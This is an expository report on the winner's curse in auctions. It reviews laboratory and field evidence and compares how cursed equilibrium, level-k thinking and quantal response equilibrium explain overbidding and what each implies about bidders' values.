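# The winner's curse under three models of bounded rationality, and the payoffs each infers from the same bids

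## What is the winner's curse, and why can values not be read directly from bids?

The winner's curse is the tendency of auction winners to overpay for an object whose worth nobody knows for certain at the time of bidding. Economists have produced it many times in the laboratory, and people have claimed to see it in sales of oil leases, book rights, companies and baseball players. It complicates the use of bids as evidence of what bidders want. A high bid ordinarily suggests that the object is worth a lot to the bidder, but a bidder under the curse bids high because of a mistake about information. Theorists disagree about what the mistake is, and each account implies a different value for the same bid.

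The winner's curse can occur even in an auction for a jar of coins. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran sealed-bid auctions with 419 MBA students in twelve classes at Boston University. The lots were 800 pennies, 160 nickels, and two heaps of paper clips with a stated cash value per clip. Every lot was worth exactly $8, which the students did not know, and the winner received that value minus the winning bid. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, point out that a handful of extremely high bids raised that average, but the average winning bid still exceeded $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions.

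The winners were too optimistic, although the students as a group were not, because bids rose with estimates and so whoever estimated highest won. Telling students that they faced more rivals (the groups ranged from 4 to 26) had no significant effect on their bids, even though a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates.

According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, three employees of the oil company Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, coined the term "winner's curse" in a 1971 paper, after a lease sale in which Arco won every tract it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They argued that companies based their bids on their own estimates of a tract's reserves, which might be right on average, and forgot that a company mostly wins the tracts it has overestimated. Thaler (1988) quotes them as saying that a bidder who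 wins against 50 others should feel "ill." A later mathematical paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, supported the hypothesis with a formal model and extended it well beyond oil and gas.

Many economists doubted the story, since it required large firms to make the same expensive error year after year. Kagel and Levin mention a more cynical reading, that oil companies would all bid less if they could persuade one another that they were all bidding too much. The field data do not settle the question. In early offshore lease sales, average profits were negative on tracts that drew seven or more bidders. The curse would produce such losses, but they would also occur if firms allowed correctly for the curse and then met more competitors than the usual handful they expected. Researchers therefore turned to laboratory experiments, where the experimenter knows what the object is worth and what each bidder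 knew about it.

### Values, signals and auction rules

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but no bidder knows that value when bidding. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to him, and the value differs between bidders. Most real auctions mix the two. For example, a buyer may want to hang a painting and also care about its resale price. A bidder's signal, written x, is his private and imperfect information about the object's value, such as a geologist's report or a look at the jar.

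Two sets of rules matter for what follows. In both, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bid wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so a higher bid buys a better chance of winning at the cost of a smaller profit. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. His own bid then decides only whether he wins, not what he pays, and with private values he can do no better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to him. (Open auctions have close relatives among these. A falling-price Dutch auction is strategically the same as a first-price one, and in a rising-price English auction with private values a bidder does best to stay in up to his own value.)

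The benchmark for good bidding is Bayesian Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), in which every bidder best responds to correct beliefs about how others' bids depend on their signals. The standard version also assumes that bidders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average monetary profit. Overbidding means bidding above the risk-neutral equilibrium bid.

### How far winning should lower an estimate

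Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, set out the benchmark using two expected values of the object. The first, r(x), is conditional only on the bidder's own signal, x. The second, v(x,x), is also conditional on the highest rival signal being equal to x. A bidder who moves from r(x) to v(x,x) makes the full value adjustment, which corrects for what winning reveals about rivals' signals.

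Both are easy to compute in the experimental design of Kagel and Levin (1986), *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*. The experimenter draws the true value s from a wide range, with every amount equally likely. Each of N bidders then gets a signal drawn uniformly between s − a/2 and s + a/2. Bidders know a but not s.

When a bidder's signal x is not close to either end of the range, every value from x − a/2 to x + a/2 is equally likely given that signal alone. The average of these values is x, so r(x) = x.

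Now add the information that the highest rival signal is also x. The rival who holds it tells our bidder nothing new, since a signal of exactly x is just as likely under any of the candidate values. The other N − 2 rivals do, because all of them must have drawn signals below x, and that happens more easily when the true value is low. For a candidate value s, a single rival's signal falls below x with probability u = (x − s)/a + 1/2, which runs from 0 to 1. All N − 2 of them fall below x with probability u^(N−2). Weighting the candidate values accordingly gives u an average of (N − 1)/N. Since s = x + a/2 − au, the expected value is

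v(x,x) = x − a/2 + a/N.

With N = 6 and a = 24, this comes to x − 8, so a bidder with a signal of 100 should treat the object as worth 92.

In the second-price version, v(x,x) is also the equilibrium bid. It makes sense to bid as if one had just barely won because a small change in the bid affects the outcome only when the highest rival bid is close to one's own. Suppose everyone else bids 8 below their signal, so that a bidder with a signal of 100 does best to bid 92. Raising his bid to 95 matters only if the highest rival bid lies between 92 and 95, which means a rival signal between 100 and 103. A rival with a signal of 102 bids 94, which would be the right estimate for someone whose own signal was also 102. Our bidder's signal is only 100, so he would pay 94 for an object he should expect to be worth less. If he lowered his bid to 89, he would pass up objects selling for less than he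 should expect them to be worth.

The adjustment grows with the number of rivals. The table shows the equilibrium bid for a = 24 in the second-price version, and the winner's average profit if everyone bids that way and if everyone bids their signal instead.

| Bidders (N) | Equilibrium bid | Average profit, all in equilibrium | Average profit, all bidding their signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | 4.00 | 4.00 |
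| 3 | x − 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | x − 6 | 3.60 | −2.40 |
| 6 | x − 8 | 2.86 | −5.14 |
| 10 | x − 9.6 | 1.96 | −7.64 |

With two bidders, there is no third bidder whose signal must be low, so the naive bid needs no adjustment. With three, naive bidders give up all their profit and break even on average, and with four or more they lose money.

### Two definitions of the curse

Whether the naive bidders in the row for three bidders suffer the winner's curse depends on how the term is defined. Crawford and Iriberri use it for any tendency to bid above equilibrium, and by that definition the three bidders are cursed. Other researchers reserve it for winners who bid more than the object's expected value conditional on winning. Lind and Plott, in *The Winner's Curse*, similarly require winners to bid systematically above the object's actual value and so lose money. The three naive bidders break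 even, so they don't meet either of these stricter definitions.

In a first-price auction, the two definitions differ widely. Away from the bottom of the range, the equilibrium bid in the Kagel-Levin design is very nearly x − a/2, the lowest amount the object could be worth. The break-even bid is the object's expected value given only that one holds the highest of N signals, which is x − a/2 + a/(N + 1). This is slightly below v(x,x), because the best rival signal may be anything below x instead of exactly x. With six bidders and a = 24, the equilibrium bid is about x − 12 and the break-even bid about x − 8.6. Someone who bids x − 10 therefore bids above equilibrium but still makes money on average.

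Kagel and Levin report that experimental subjects with some experience of such auctions earned $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, where equilibrium bidding would have earned $7.48. In groups of six or seven they lost $0.54 per auction, where equilibrium bidding would have earned $4.82. Beginners did much worse, with profits averaging −$2.57 over their first nine auctions. In those auctions, 82% of the highest bids were above the expected value conditional on holding the highest signal, and 40% of the subjects went bankrupt.

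The bankruptcies raised the objection that subjects, who could lose no more than a small starting balance, may have bid high as a gamble rather than through misunderstanding. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their subjects held enough cash to make the gamble unprofitable. Lind and Plott ran auctions in which subjects had agreed to work off any final debt by photocopying and running errands, and the losses largely persisted. The objection also does not explain why the worst bidding came in larger groups, since the gamble is more profitable against fewer rivals. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995), in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior*, found a related failure in second-price auctions. Their subjects did not lower their bids as rivals were added, although equilibrium bids fall, as in the table above.

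Theorists commonly use "winner's curse" in a third sense, to mean the gap between the naive estimate and the estimate conditional on winning. This gap comes from the bidders' information, so it exists even when they allow for it perfectly. In this report, "value adjustment" means the correction for the gap, and "winner's curse" means what happens when bidders correct too little.

### The maximum-value auction

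Bidding correctly in the Kagel-Levin design requires a good deal of statistical reasoning. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, used an auction in which finding the right bid takes only two short steps. Each of two bidders independently receives a whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. The object is worth the higher of the two numbers to both bidders, and they bid for it under the second-price rule.

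Given only a bidder's own signal x, the expected value of the object is r(x) = (x² + x + 110)/22. A bidder with a signal of 4 should expect about 5.9, since the rival's signal may well be higher. But v(x,x) = x, so if the rival's signal is also 4, the object is worth 4. Full value adjustment therefore lowers the estimate from 5.9 to 4, and the equilibrium bid equals the signal.

Bidding less than one's signal never helps. A bidder with a 4 knows that the object is worth at least 4, and a bid of 2 risks losing it to a rival's bid of 3. Bidding above 10 never helps either, because the object is never worth more than 10. If nobody bids below their signal, then for a bidder with a 4, bidding 6 instead of 4 changes the result only when the rival bids between 4 and 6. The bidder then pays the rival's bid, which is at least as high as both signals and therefore at least as high as the object's value.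 These extra wins bring no profit and sometimes a loss. If both bidders ignore this and bid r(x), a bidder with a 4 who meets a rival with a 3 pays about 5.5 for an object worth 4.

This reasoning rules out bids that can never do better than some alternative, but it does not prove that the equilibrium is unique, because an equilibrium can include such bids when they do not reduce the bidder's payoff. Ivanov and colleagues prove uniqueness among symmetric equilibria, in which both bidders follow the same rule. If the rule sometimes called for bids below the signal, both bidders would sometimes make such bids, and one would lose to, or tie with, a bid smaller than his own signal. He would gain by raising his bid to his signal. If the rule sometimes called for bids above the signal, a winner would sometimes pay more than either signal and would gain by lowering his bid. The only symmetric equilibrium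 is therefore for both to bid their signals. Asymmetric equilibria also exist. For example, one bidder can always bid 10 while the other bids his signal, and neither gains by changing. But strangers who cannot coordinate are unlikely to settle on such an equilibrium.

### From bids back to values

Many practical questions about auctions depend on what the object is worth to the bidders. A government that wants to know whether its minimum price for timber is too low needs these values, but it has only the bids. The usual remedy is structural estimation, in which the analyst assumes a rule by which bidders turn values into bids, then runs the rule backwards to infer values from bids. Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, call this "an interpretation of data through the lens of an economic model" and list equilibrium behaviour and risk neutrality among its assumptions.

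For a first-price auction with private values the inversion is simple. Let G be the probability that a bid b wins, and g the rate at which that probability rises with the bid. Raising the bid by a cent costs a cent whenever the bidder would have won anyway, which has probability G. It gains the margin between value and bid in the few extra cases it wins, and those arrive at rate g. At the best bid the two effects balance, so

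value = b + G/g.

Everything on the right can be estimated from a record of bids. Suppose the only rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. A bid of 30 then wins with probability 0.6, g is 0.02, and the inferred value is 60. But if the bidder simply bids three-quarters of an object's worth out of habit, the true value is 40. The inferred value is 50% too high because the bidder did not follow the assumed rule. That rule, together with its assumptions about beliefs and errors, is the behavioural model, and the inferred value depends on it as much as on the bids.

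Values are harder to infer from bids in a common-value auction, because the same formula recovers v(x,x), which combines the bidder's signal with an inference about everyone else's. Athey and Haile show that, without further restrictions, bids from a common-value auction are equally consistent with a private-value auction in which each bidder's value equals v(x,x), even if every bidder plays the equilibrium strategy. If bidders may also be making mistakes, a bid of 92 in the six-bidder second-price auction could come from someone with a signal of 100 who adjusted fully, or from someone with a signal of 92 who did not adjust at all and should have bid 84.

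In the laboratory the experimenter knows the signals, but a bid can still have more than one explanation. Suppose a bidder with a signal of 100 bids 100, which is 8 above equilibrium. He may have made no value adjustment, or he may have adjusted fully and get 8 worth of pleasure from winning, in which case 100 is exactly what he should bid. Bazerman and Samuelson noted in 1983 that a bidder might overpay knowingly and feel no regret, because winning "has some psychological utility in itself".

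Analysts who agree that the bidder made a mistake can still explain it in three ways. In cursed equilibrium, bidders correctly anticipate how high others will bid but underestimate how much those bids depend on what the others know. In level-k thinking, bidders respond sensibly to an oversimplified belief about the other bidders, such as that they bid at random. In quantal response equilibrium, bidders have correct beliefs but choose imprecisely, making an error less often the more it costs them.

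## How do cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking turn wrong beliefs into overbidding?

Cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking both explain overbidding as the result of a false belief about rivals. In both models, the bidder cares only about money and bids as well as he can given that belief. The two false beliefs lead to the same bid in one common case and move bids in opposite directions in others.

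### Cursed equilibrium

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) illustrates the cursed bidder's error with a used car. A buyer and a seller can trade at a fixed price of $1,000. The car is either a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is, and the buyer thinks the two are equally likely. No seller will sell a good car for $1,000, so only lemons are for sale and the buyer should refuse. But suppose the buyer knows that half of all sellers agree to sell and doesn't connect this with the condition of their cars. He then thinks he has an even chance of getting a good car, values the purchase at $1,500, and ends up buying a lemon.

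The mistake can also be partial. Cursedness, written χ, is the weight a player puts on the false belief that other people act the same way whatever they know, and he puts 1 − χ on the truth. A χ-cursed buyer thinks the car has a χ/2 chance of being good and values it at $1,500 × χ, so he buys if χ is above two-thirds.

To state this generally, let σ(a|t) be the probability that the other players take actions a when their private information is t. Let σ̄(a) be the average of that probability over everything t might be, given what the player himself knows. A χ-cursed player behaves as if others who know t take actions a with probability

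χσ̄(a) + (1 − χ)σ(a|t).

This expression averages to σ̄(a) over t, so he correctly predicts how often other people take each action, whatever his χ. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every player best responds to beliefs of this form. A χ of 0 gives ordinary equilibrium, and a player with a χ of 1 is fully cursed.

Eyster and Rabin found a convenient way to solve for such equilibria. A χ-cursed player makes the same choices as a player with correct beliefs and different payoffs, namely a weighted average of the true payoff and the payoff he would expect from his own information alone. In a common-value auction, this amounts to treating the object as worth

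(1 − χ) × (its actual value) + χr(x),

where r(x) is its expected value given only the bidder's own signal x. The second term depends on nobody else's signal, just like a private value. So a partly cursed bidder acts like an uncursed one for whom the object is partly a matter of personal taste. Eyster and Rabin use this as a mathematical shortcut, but it also means that one can redescribe a mistaken belief as a preference without changing a single bid.

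### What a cursed bidder bids

With the payoffs rewritten, the usual argument for second-price auctions carries over, and a bidder should bid what the object seems to be worth when the highest rival signal equals his own:

b(x) = (1 − χ)v(x,x) + χr(x).

In other words, a cursed bidder makes only a fraction 1 − χ of the full value adjustment. In the Kagel-Levin design, where each of N signals lies within a/2 of the true value, r(x) is x and the full adjustment is a/2 − a/N, or a(N − 2)/(2N). The bid becomes

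b(x) = x − (1 − χ)a(N − 2)/(2N).

With six bidders and a = 24, the bid is x − 8(1 − χ). A bidder with a signal of 100 bids 92 if uncursed (χ = 0), 96 if half-cursed (χ = 0.5) and 100 if fully cursed (χ = 1).

The damage from a given χ grows with the number of bidders. If all six bidders share the same χ, the winner's average profit is 2.86 − 8χ, which turns negative once χ passes about 0.36. The threshold is 0.6 with four bidders and about 0.2 with ten. With three, even fully cursed bidders break even. More generally, Eyster and Rabin prove that in second-price auctions that meet a symmetry condition, cursed bidders can lose money on average only if there are at least four of them. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any χ above zero leads to losses once there are enough bidders. Bidders with the same χ in every auction would therefore lose money only in the larger groups. Some researchers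 had suggested that people think differently in large auctions because losses appear there, but these results make that explanation unnecessary.

A fully cursed bidder in the second-price version also ignores the number of rivals, because N does not appear in r(x) = x. This matches what Kagel, Levin and Harstad found: their second-price subjects did not lower their bids as the number of rivals rose. A partly cursed bidder would lower his bid, but by less than he should.

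In a first-price auction a bidder must also leave himself a profit, and the rule value = b + G/g shows how much. G is the probability of winning, which for a bidder with a typical signal is 1/N, his chance of holding the highest one. The rate g at which a higher bid wins extra auctions is 1/a. A bidder therefore bids a/N less than the object seems worth when he barely wins:

b(x) = x − (1 − χ)a(N − 2)/(2N) − a/N.

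The exact formula has one more term, which is negligible unless the signal is near the bottom of the range. With six bidders and a = 24, the uncursed bid is x − 12, the half-cursed bid is x − 8 and the fully cursed bid is x − 4. The break-even bid is about x − 8.6, so half-cursed bidders already lose a little on average.

In equilibrium, the bid is x − a/2 however many bidders there are. More competition is a reason to bid closer to one's estimate, but winning against more rivals is also a stronger sign that the estimate is too high, and in this design the two effects cancel. A fully cursed bidder accounts only for the competition, so his bid rises from x − 8 with three bidders to x − 4 with six and x − 2.4 with ten.

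### Level-k types

A cursed bidder still has accurate expectations about how high others will bid, and it is unclear how a newcomer would form them. Crawford and Iriberri model people who have had no chance to learn, using the level-k model, which describes people's first attempts at simpler experimental games fairly well. An L0 bidder follows a fixed naive rule. An L1 bidder assumes that all his rivals are L0 and best responds to them, and an L2 bidder does the same with L1 rivals. Crawford and Iriberri stop at L2 because higher types appear to be rare. L0 bidders also seem to be rare, and they matter mainly because L1 bidders believe they are facing them.

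To find his equilibrium bid, a bidder needs to know how others bid, which depends on how they expect him to bid. Level-k thinking avoids this circularity because an L1 bidder works out his bid in one step and an L2 bidder in two.

Crawford and Iriberri consider two kinds of L0. A random L0 ignores his signal and is equally likely to make any bid in the feasible range. A truthful L0 bids r(x), the value his own signal suggests. A "random L1" bidder expects random L0 rivals but does not bid at random himself, and the other names work the same way.

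A random L1 bidder in a second-price auction believes that his rivals' bids have nothing to do with their signals, so he thinks he learns nothing about those signals by outbidding them. He therefore values the object at r(x) whether he wins or loses, and he bids r(x), which is also the fully cursed bid.

The two bidders still hold different beliefs. In the Kagel-Levin design with a = 24, a random L1 with a signal of 100 expects rival bids to be spread evenly between 76 and 124. A fully cursed bidder with the same signal, playing against others like himself, correctly expects them to cluster nearer 100. But in a second-price auction, a bidder who thinks rival bids carry no information about the item's value sees his own estimate as the best bid, wherever he expects those bids to fall. Both therefore bid 100, and an analyst could tell them apart only by the pattern of their random errors, because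 the loss a bidder expects from a given error depends on where he expects the rival bids to be.

In a first-price auction, the expected spread of rival bids does matter. A random L1 thinks that a bid of b beats all N − 1 rivals with probability ((b − x + a)/2a)^(N−1). He maximizes this probability times his profit, x − b, by bidding x − a/N. This again equals the fully cursed bid, but here the match is a coincidence that depends on the range of L0's bids. If they covered only the range from x − a/2 to x + a/2, a random L1 would bid x − a/(2N). With six bidders and a = 24, he would bid x − 2 instead of x − 4.

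### Why an L2 bidder bids too little

A random L2 expects his rivals to be random L1s, who bid their signals in the second-price version. He can therefore infer their signals from their bids, and he takes into account what winning would reveal.

Suppose again that there are six bidders, a = 24 and the L2 bidder's signal is 100. In equilibrium, he would bid 92, and a rival who also bid 92 would have a signal of 100. But the L2 bidder thinks a rival who bids 92 has a signal of only 92. If he barely won at that price, he would conclude that none of the five other signals was above 92. That is worse news than the equilibrium bidder gets, and it lowers the expected value to about 90.7, so he should not be willing to pay 92.

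To find the bid he settles on, let y be the highest rival signal. When y is below x (by less than a), the expected value of the object is

v(x,y) = x − a/2 + a/N − (x − y)/N.

The L2 bidder believes that the price he pays equals y, so he lowers his bid until the object is worth exactly what he would pay for it, b = v(x,b). The solution is

b = x − (a/2)(N − 2)/(N − 1).

In the example he bids 90.4, which is 1.6 below equilibrium. Crawford and Iriberri describe bids as strategic substitutes in this respect, because the higher a bidder expects others to bid for any given signal, the lower the value that winning implies, and the less he should bid himself. If the other bidders were all fully cursed, x − 9.6 would be the most profitable rule for him to follow.

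In a first-price auction the underbidding disappears. An L2 bidder with a signal of 100 expects rivals to bid 4 below their signals, and the object again seems worth about 90.7 when he barely wins. But he also expects to win less often than in equilibrium, so raising his bid costs him little, because he pays the higher price only when he wins. He therefore subtracts only 2.7 from his estimate instead of 4. The smaller subtraction offsets his lower estimate, and he bids 88, the same as in equilibrium. Crawford and Iriberri's *Supplement to "Level-k Auctions"* (2007) shows that this cancellation comes from the design. With other signal distributions, L2 bidders may bid above or below equilibrium.

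The types that start from a truthful L0 bid quite differently. In the second-price version, a truthful L0 bids his signal, as a random L1 does. A truthful L1 therefore imagines the same rivals as a random L2 and also bids x − 9.6. A truthful L2 expects everyone else to bid 9.6 below their signals, so he takes a rival bid of 100 to mean a signal of 109.6 and would be pleased to win at 100. His bid has no simple formula, but solving the equation in the *Supplement* for six bidders gives about x + 8.5. He overbids by twice as much as a fully cursed bidder because he thinks everyone else bids too cautiously.

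The table lists the bids for six bidders and a = 24.

| Bidder | Second-price bid | First-price bid (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | x − 8 | x − 12 |
| Half-cursed (χ = 0.5) | x − 4 | x − 8 |
| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | x | x − 4 |
| Random L1 | x | x − 4 |
| Random L2 | x − 9.6 | x − 12 |
| Truthful L0 | x | x |
| Truthful L1 | x − 9.6 | x − 12 |
| Truthful L2 | x + 8.5 | x − 12 |

Cursed bidders can be anywhere between the equilibrium bid and the fully cursed bid, but never outside that range. Level-k types sit at a few separate points, some of them outside it. A person who consistently bids x − 4 in the second-price auction looks half-cursed, and no level-k type matches him. For a person who bids x − 9.6 it is the other way round. The level-k account of the winner's curse also depends heavily on random L1 bidders being common, since in the first-price version they are the only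 type above L0 who overbids. (By Crawford and Iriberri's estimates, they usually are common.)

### When the same errors lower bids

Neither kind of error always raises bids. Avery and Kagel (1997) ran second-price auctions with two bidders, who each received a signal drawn evenly from the range 1 to 4. The object was worth the sum of the two signals, so each bidder knew one part of the value and had to guess the other.

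The average signal is 2.5, so r(x) = x + 2.5. If the rival's signal is also x, the object is worth 2x, which is the equilibrium bid. A χ-cursed bidder bids

b(x) = (2 − χ)x + 2.5χ.

A fully cursed bidder bids 3.5 with a signal of 1, when he should bid 2, and 6.5 with a signal of 4, when he should bid 8. He bids too little with the high signal because he overlooks that a rival who bids nearly as much as he does probably has a high signal too, which makes the object worth more than his own signal suggests. Cursedness in this auction makes bids respond less to signals, raising the low bids and lowering the high ones.

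Eyster and Rabin find that the inexperienced subjects' bids rose by about 1.00 for each extra unit of signal, which is the fully cursed slope and flatter than the equilibrium slope of 2. Overconfidence about one's own information cannot explain this, because each subject knew his own half with certainty. Risk aversion cannot explain it either, because it does not change the equilibrium here. Eyster and Rabin concede that people who like to bid near the middle of the range would produce the same pattern, but they reply that this habit would not explain overbidding in designs like Kagel and Levin's, where subjects bid too much at every signal.

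A random L1 also bids x + 2.5 in this auction. An L2 believes his rival is a random L1 who bids y + 2.5, where y is the rival's signal. If the L2 wins, he pays y + 2.5 for an object worth x + y, so he expects a profit of x − 2.5 whatever the price. He therefore wants to win every time if his signal is above 2.5 and never if it is below. Crawford and Iriberri have him bid 6.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, the highest and lowest bids that an L1 rival could make. His bid jumps by 3 as his signal passes 2.5, whereas a cursed bidder's bid rises smoothly.

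The error can even lower every bid. Eyster and Rabin consider two bidders with signals between 0 and 1 and an object worth the lower of the two signals. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal x bids x, because that is what the object is worth if the rival's signal is also x. A fully cursed bidder bids the value he expects given only his own signal. This is x − x²/2, which is less than x because the rival's signal may be lower, so he always underbids. In the maximum-value auction of Ivanov and colleagues, where the object is worth the higher of the two signals, he always overbids.

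Holt and Sherman (1994) built an experiment around such reversals, in a setting with only one buyer. The buyer makes an offer for a firm without knowing its value, and the firm is worth one and a half times as much to him as to its owner. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer above it. A higher offer therefore buys a better firm on average, and a cursed buyer underrates this effect. Depending on the range of possible values, he may offer too much, too little or the right amount. Eyster and Rabin compare the predictions with the average offers:

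| Treatment | Uncursed offer | Fully cursed offer | Subjects' average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursedness has no effect | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Cursedness raises the offer | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Cursedness lowers the offer | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A general taste for buying would raise offers in all three treatments, so it doesn't easily explain the third. Cursedness correctly predicts the direction of the error in all three. But in the last two treatments, subjects' offers were further off than even a fully cursed buyer's would be, so something else probably contributed too.

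### What could justify a χ between 0 and 1?

Eyster and Rabin sketch a plausible origin for full cursedness, though they do not model it formally. If each new generation of bidders can look up past bids, but not the signals behind them or what the objects turned out to be worth, they will learn how high bids tend to be but not how bids relate to signals. This explanation fits some real markets better than it fits the laboratory. Crawford and Iriberri point out that in most of the relevant experiments, subjects saw everyone's bids and signals after each round. Subjects could therefore have found the connection, but Crawford and Iriberri suggest they may not have thought to look for it.

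Partial cursedness is much harder to explain. Eyster and Rabin admit that a similar learning story for intermediate values of χ "seems more doubtful". Crawford and Iriberri argue that a bidder who realises there may be a connection between other bidders' bids and their information has no obvious reason to work it out only partially.

One can also read χ as the proportion of a population that is fully cursed, with everyone else reasoning correctly. Cohen and Li (2022) mention this alternative in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, where they treat partial cursedness as an "as-if" model because a partly cursed player would have to work out the correct belief in order to give it only part of the weight. The two readings predict different individual bids. If everyone is half-cursed, all six bidders in the second-price example bid x − 4. If half of them are fully cursed, that half bids x and the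 others bid x − 8 or a little less. The average bid could be much the same in both cases, so averages are poor evidence that anybody is half-cursed.

Philippe Jehiel's theory of analogy-based expectations gives a more concrete account of partial understanding, in which people sort situations into groups and learn only how others behave on average within each group. A bidder who puts all his rivals in one group, whatever their signals, is fully cursed. If he separated rivals with low signals from rivals with high ones, he would grasp part of the connection between signals and bids. But the analyst has to choose the groups, and the predictions depend on that choice, whereas Eyster and Rabin use only one number, χ. They defend their approach mainly as a practical tool, and propose to judge it by whether a single χ per person describes his behaviour across different games.

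People seem to be less cursed about things they have actually seen. In Cohen and Li's theory, players learn from events they observe but neglect what they would learn from events they only imagine. Someone who writes down a sealed bid has to imagine winning. In a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone claims the object, a bidder can see that nobody has claimed it yet, which suggests that the other signals are not very high. Ordinary cursed equilibrium predicts the same bids in Dutch and first-price auctions, but Cohen and Li predict lower bids in the Dutch auction, in line with the experimental results they cite. They also describe an experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker in which traders could learn about an asset from its price. Among the trades where this information made a difference, traders ignored it in 37% of cases when they had to commit before seeing the price, and in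 19% when they saw the price first. If this is right, χ depends on both the person and the situation, and an estimate from sealed-bid auctions may not apply to open ones.

### How much depends on the choice of L0?

With level-k thinking, the analyst has no χ to explain but has to specify L0, and the predictions depend heavily on that choice. In the second-price auction with six bidders, if L0 is random, an L1 overbids by 8 and an L2 underbids by 1.6. If L0 is truthful, an L1 underbids by 1.6 and an L2 overbids by about 16.5. An analyst who allows both kinds of L0 can find a type to match very different bids, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model.

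The results also depend on how each L0 is defined. "Truthful" could mean bidding one's signal instead of r(x). The two are the same in the Kagel-Levin design, but not in Avery and Kagel's. There, an L1 who expected his rival to bid y would expect to pay y for an object worth x + y. Every win would look profitable, so he would want to outbid his rival at any signal. With a random L0, L1 ignores the information in winning only if L0's bids are completely unrelated to L0's signal. Crawford and Iriberri mention a possible L0 who bids at random below his own value. His bids would tend to rise with his signal, so an L1 who outbid him would learn something about that signal.

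Their defence is that L0 represents where a person's thinking starts, before he considers how others would reason, so it should be as simple as possible. The random version also follows most earlier work on level-k models. They include the truthful version because they see no reason to rule it out for every subject in advance, and they report how their estimates change without it. They regard the choice of L0 as an empirical question. This is reasonable, but the model's success in auctions is stronger evidence for it if the same L0 also works elsewhere than if the analyst picked it to fit the auction data.

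### The problem of private-value auctions

Subjects in first-price private-value auctions also usually bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium, which cursed equilibrium cannot explain. If a bidder knows what the object is worth to him, his rivals' signals don't affect that value, so v(x,x) and r(x) both equal x, and χ drops out of the formula. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that cursed and ordinary equilibrium coincide whenever no player could learn anything about his own payoffs from other players' private information.

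Level-k thinking does only slightly better at explaining overbidding in private-value auctions. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a random L1 thinks that a bid of b wins with probability b/100, so his best bid is half his value. An L2 expects his rival to bid like this L1, with bids spread evenly between 0 and 50, so his best bid is also half his value, which is the equilibrium bid. Most private-value experiments have used evenly spread values, for which Crawford and Iriberri's types all bid as in equilibrium. The types can bid differently when values are unevenly spread, so the model could explain some overbidding in those auctions.

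One response is that people overbid in private-value auctions for a reason other than cursedness. Eyster and Rabin accept that players make many errors unrelated to cursedness. But if the same reason also operates in common-value auctions, an analyst who leaves it out will attribute too much of the overbidding to χ. This may be why the best-fitting χ in first-price auctions with three bidders is above 1, even though χ is a weight and should not exceed 1.

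Another response is to look for a single false belief that explains overbidding in both common-value and private-value auctions. Breitmoser (2016), in *Knowing me, imagining you*, says he is not aware of independent evidence for the belief behind cursed equilibrium. He proposes that bidders overestimate how likely their rivals are to have the same signal or value as they do, a tendency psychologists have documented in many other settings. In a common-value auction, a bidder with this belief underestimates how far the other signals probably are below his own when he wins. In a first-price private-value auction, he expects closer competition than he will face and bids higher to beat it.

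In second-price auctions with private values, however, false beliefs about rivals cannot explain overbidding, because bidding one's own value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever rivals do. Crawford and Iriberri note that experimental subjects still bid above their values. They suspect that some people realize they will not have to pay their own bid but overlook that a higher bid can make them win at a price above what the object is worth to them. People who make this mistake in private-value auctions will presumably also make it in common-value auctions, where their bids will look like those of people with false beliefs about their rivals.

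## How can quantal response produce overbidding when beliefs are correct?

A false belief about rivals cannot explain why someone bids above his own value in a second-price private-value auction, but the mistake may cost him very little. If the object is worth 50 to him and he bids 53, he loses money only when the highest rival bid lands between 50 and 53, and then he loses at most 3. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), bidders have correct beliefs but choose imprecisely, making costly errors less often than those that lose them little. If bidding too high costs less than bidding too low, most of the errors will be overbids.

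### The logit rule

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, adapted the idea from statistical models of individual choice. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace those models to experiments on perception in which people said which of two lights was brighter. People seldom get this wrong when one light is much brighter, but their answers become closer to random as the difference shrinks. In QRE, expected payoffs replace brightness.

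In the most common version, called logit, a bidder with signal x chooses the bid b with probability

Pr(b|x) = exp(λU(b|x)) / Σ exp(λU(a|x)).

Here U(b|x) is the expected payoff from bidding b, and the sum runs over every possible bid a. The precision λ measures how strongly his choices respond to expected payoffs. At λ = 0 he picks a bid at random, and as λ grows he concentrates on the best bid, or bids if several tie. If one bid's expected payoff is d higher than another's, he is exp(λd) times as likely to choose it. With λ = 3.59, he is 36 times as likely to choose a bid whose expected payoff is 1 higher, but only 1.4 times as likely if it is 0.1 higher.

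The formula follows if the bidder adds a random term to the expected payoff of each bid and picks the bid with the highest total, provided the terms are independent draws from one particular bell-like distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this term could be an error in calculating the payoff or a real payoff from that bid that the analyst left out, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

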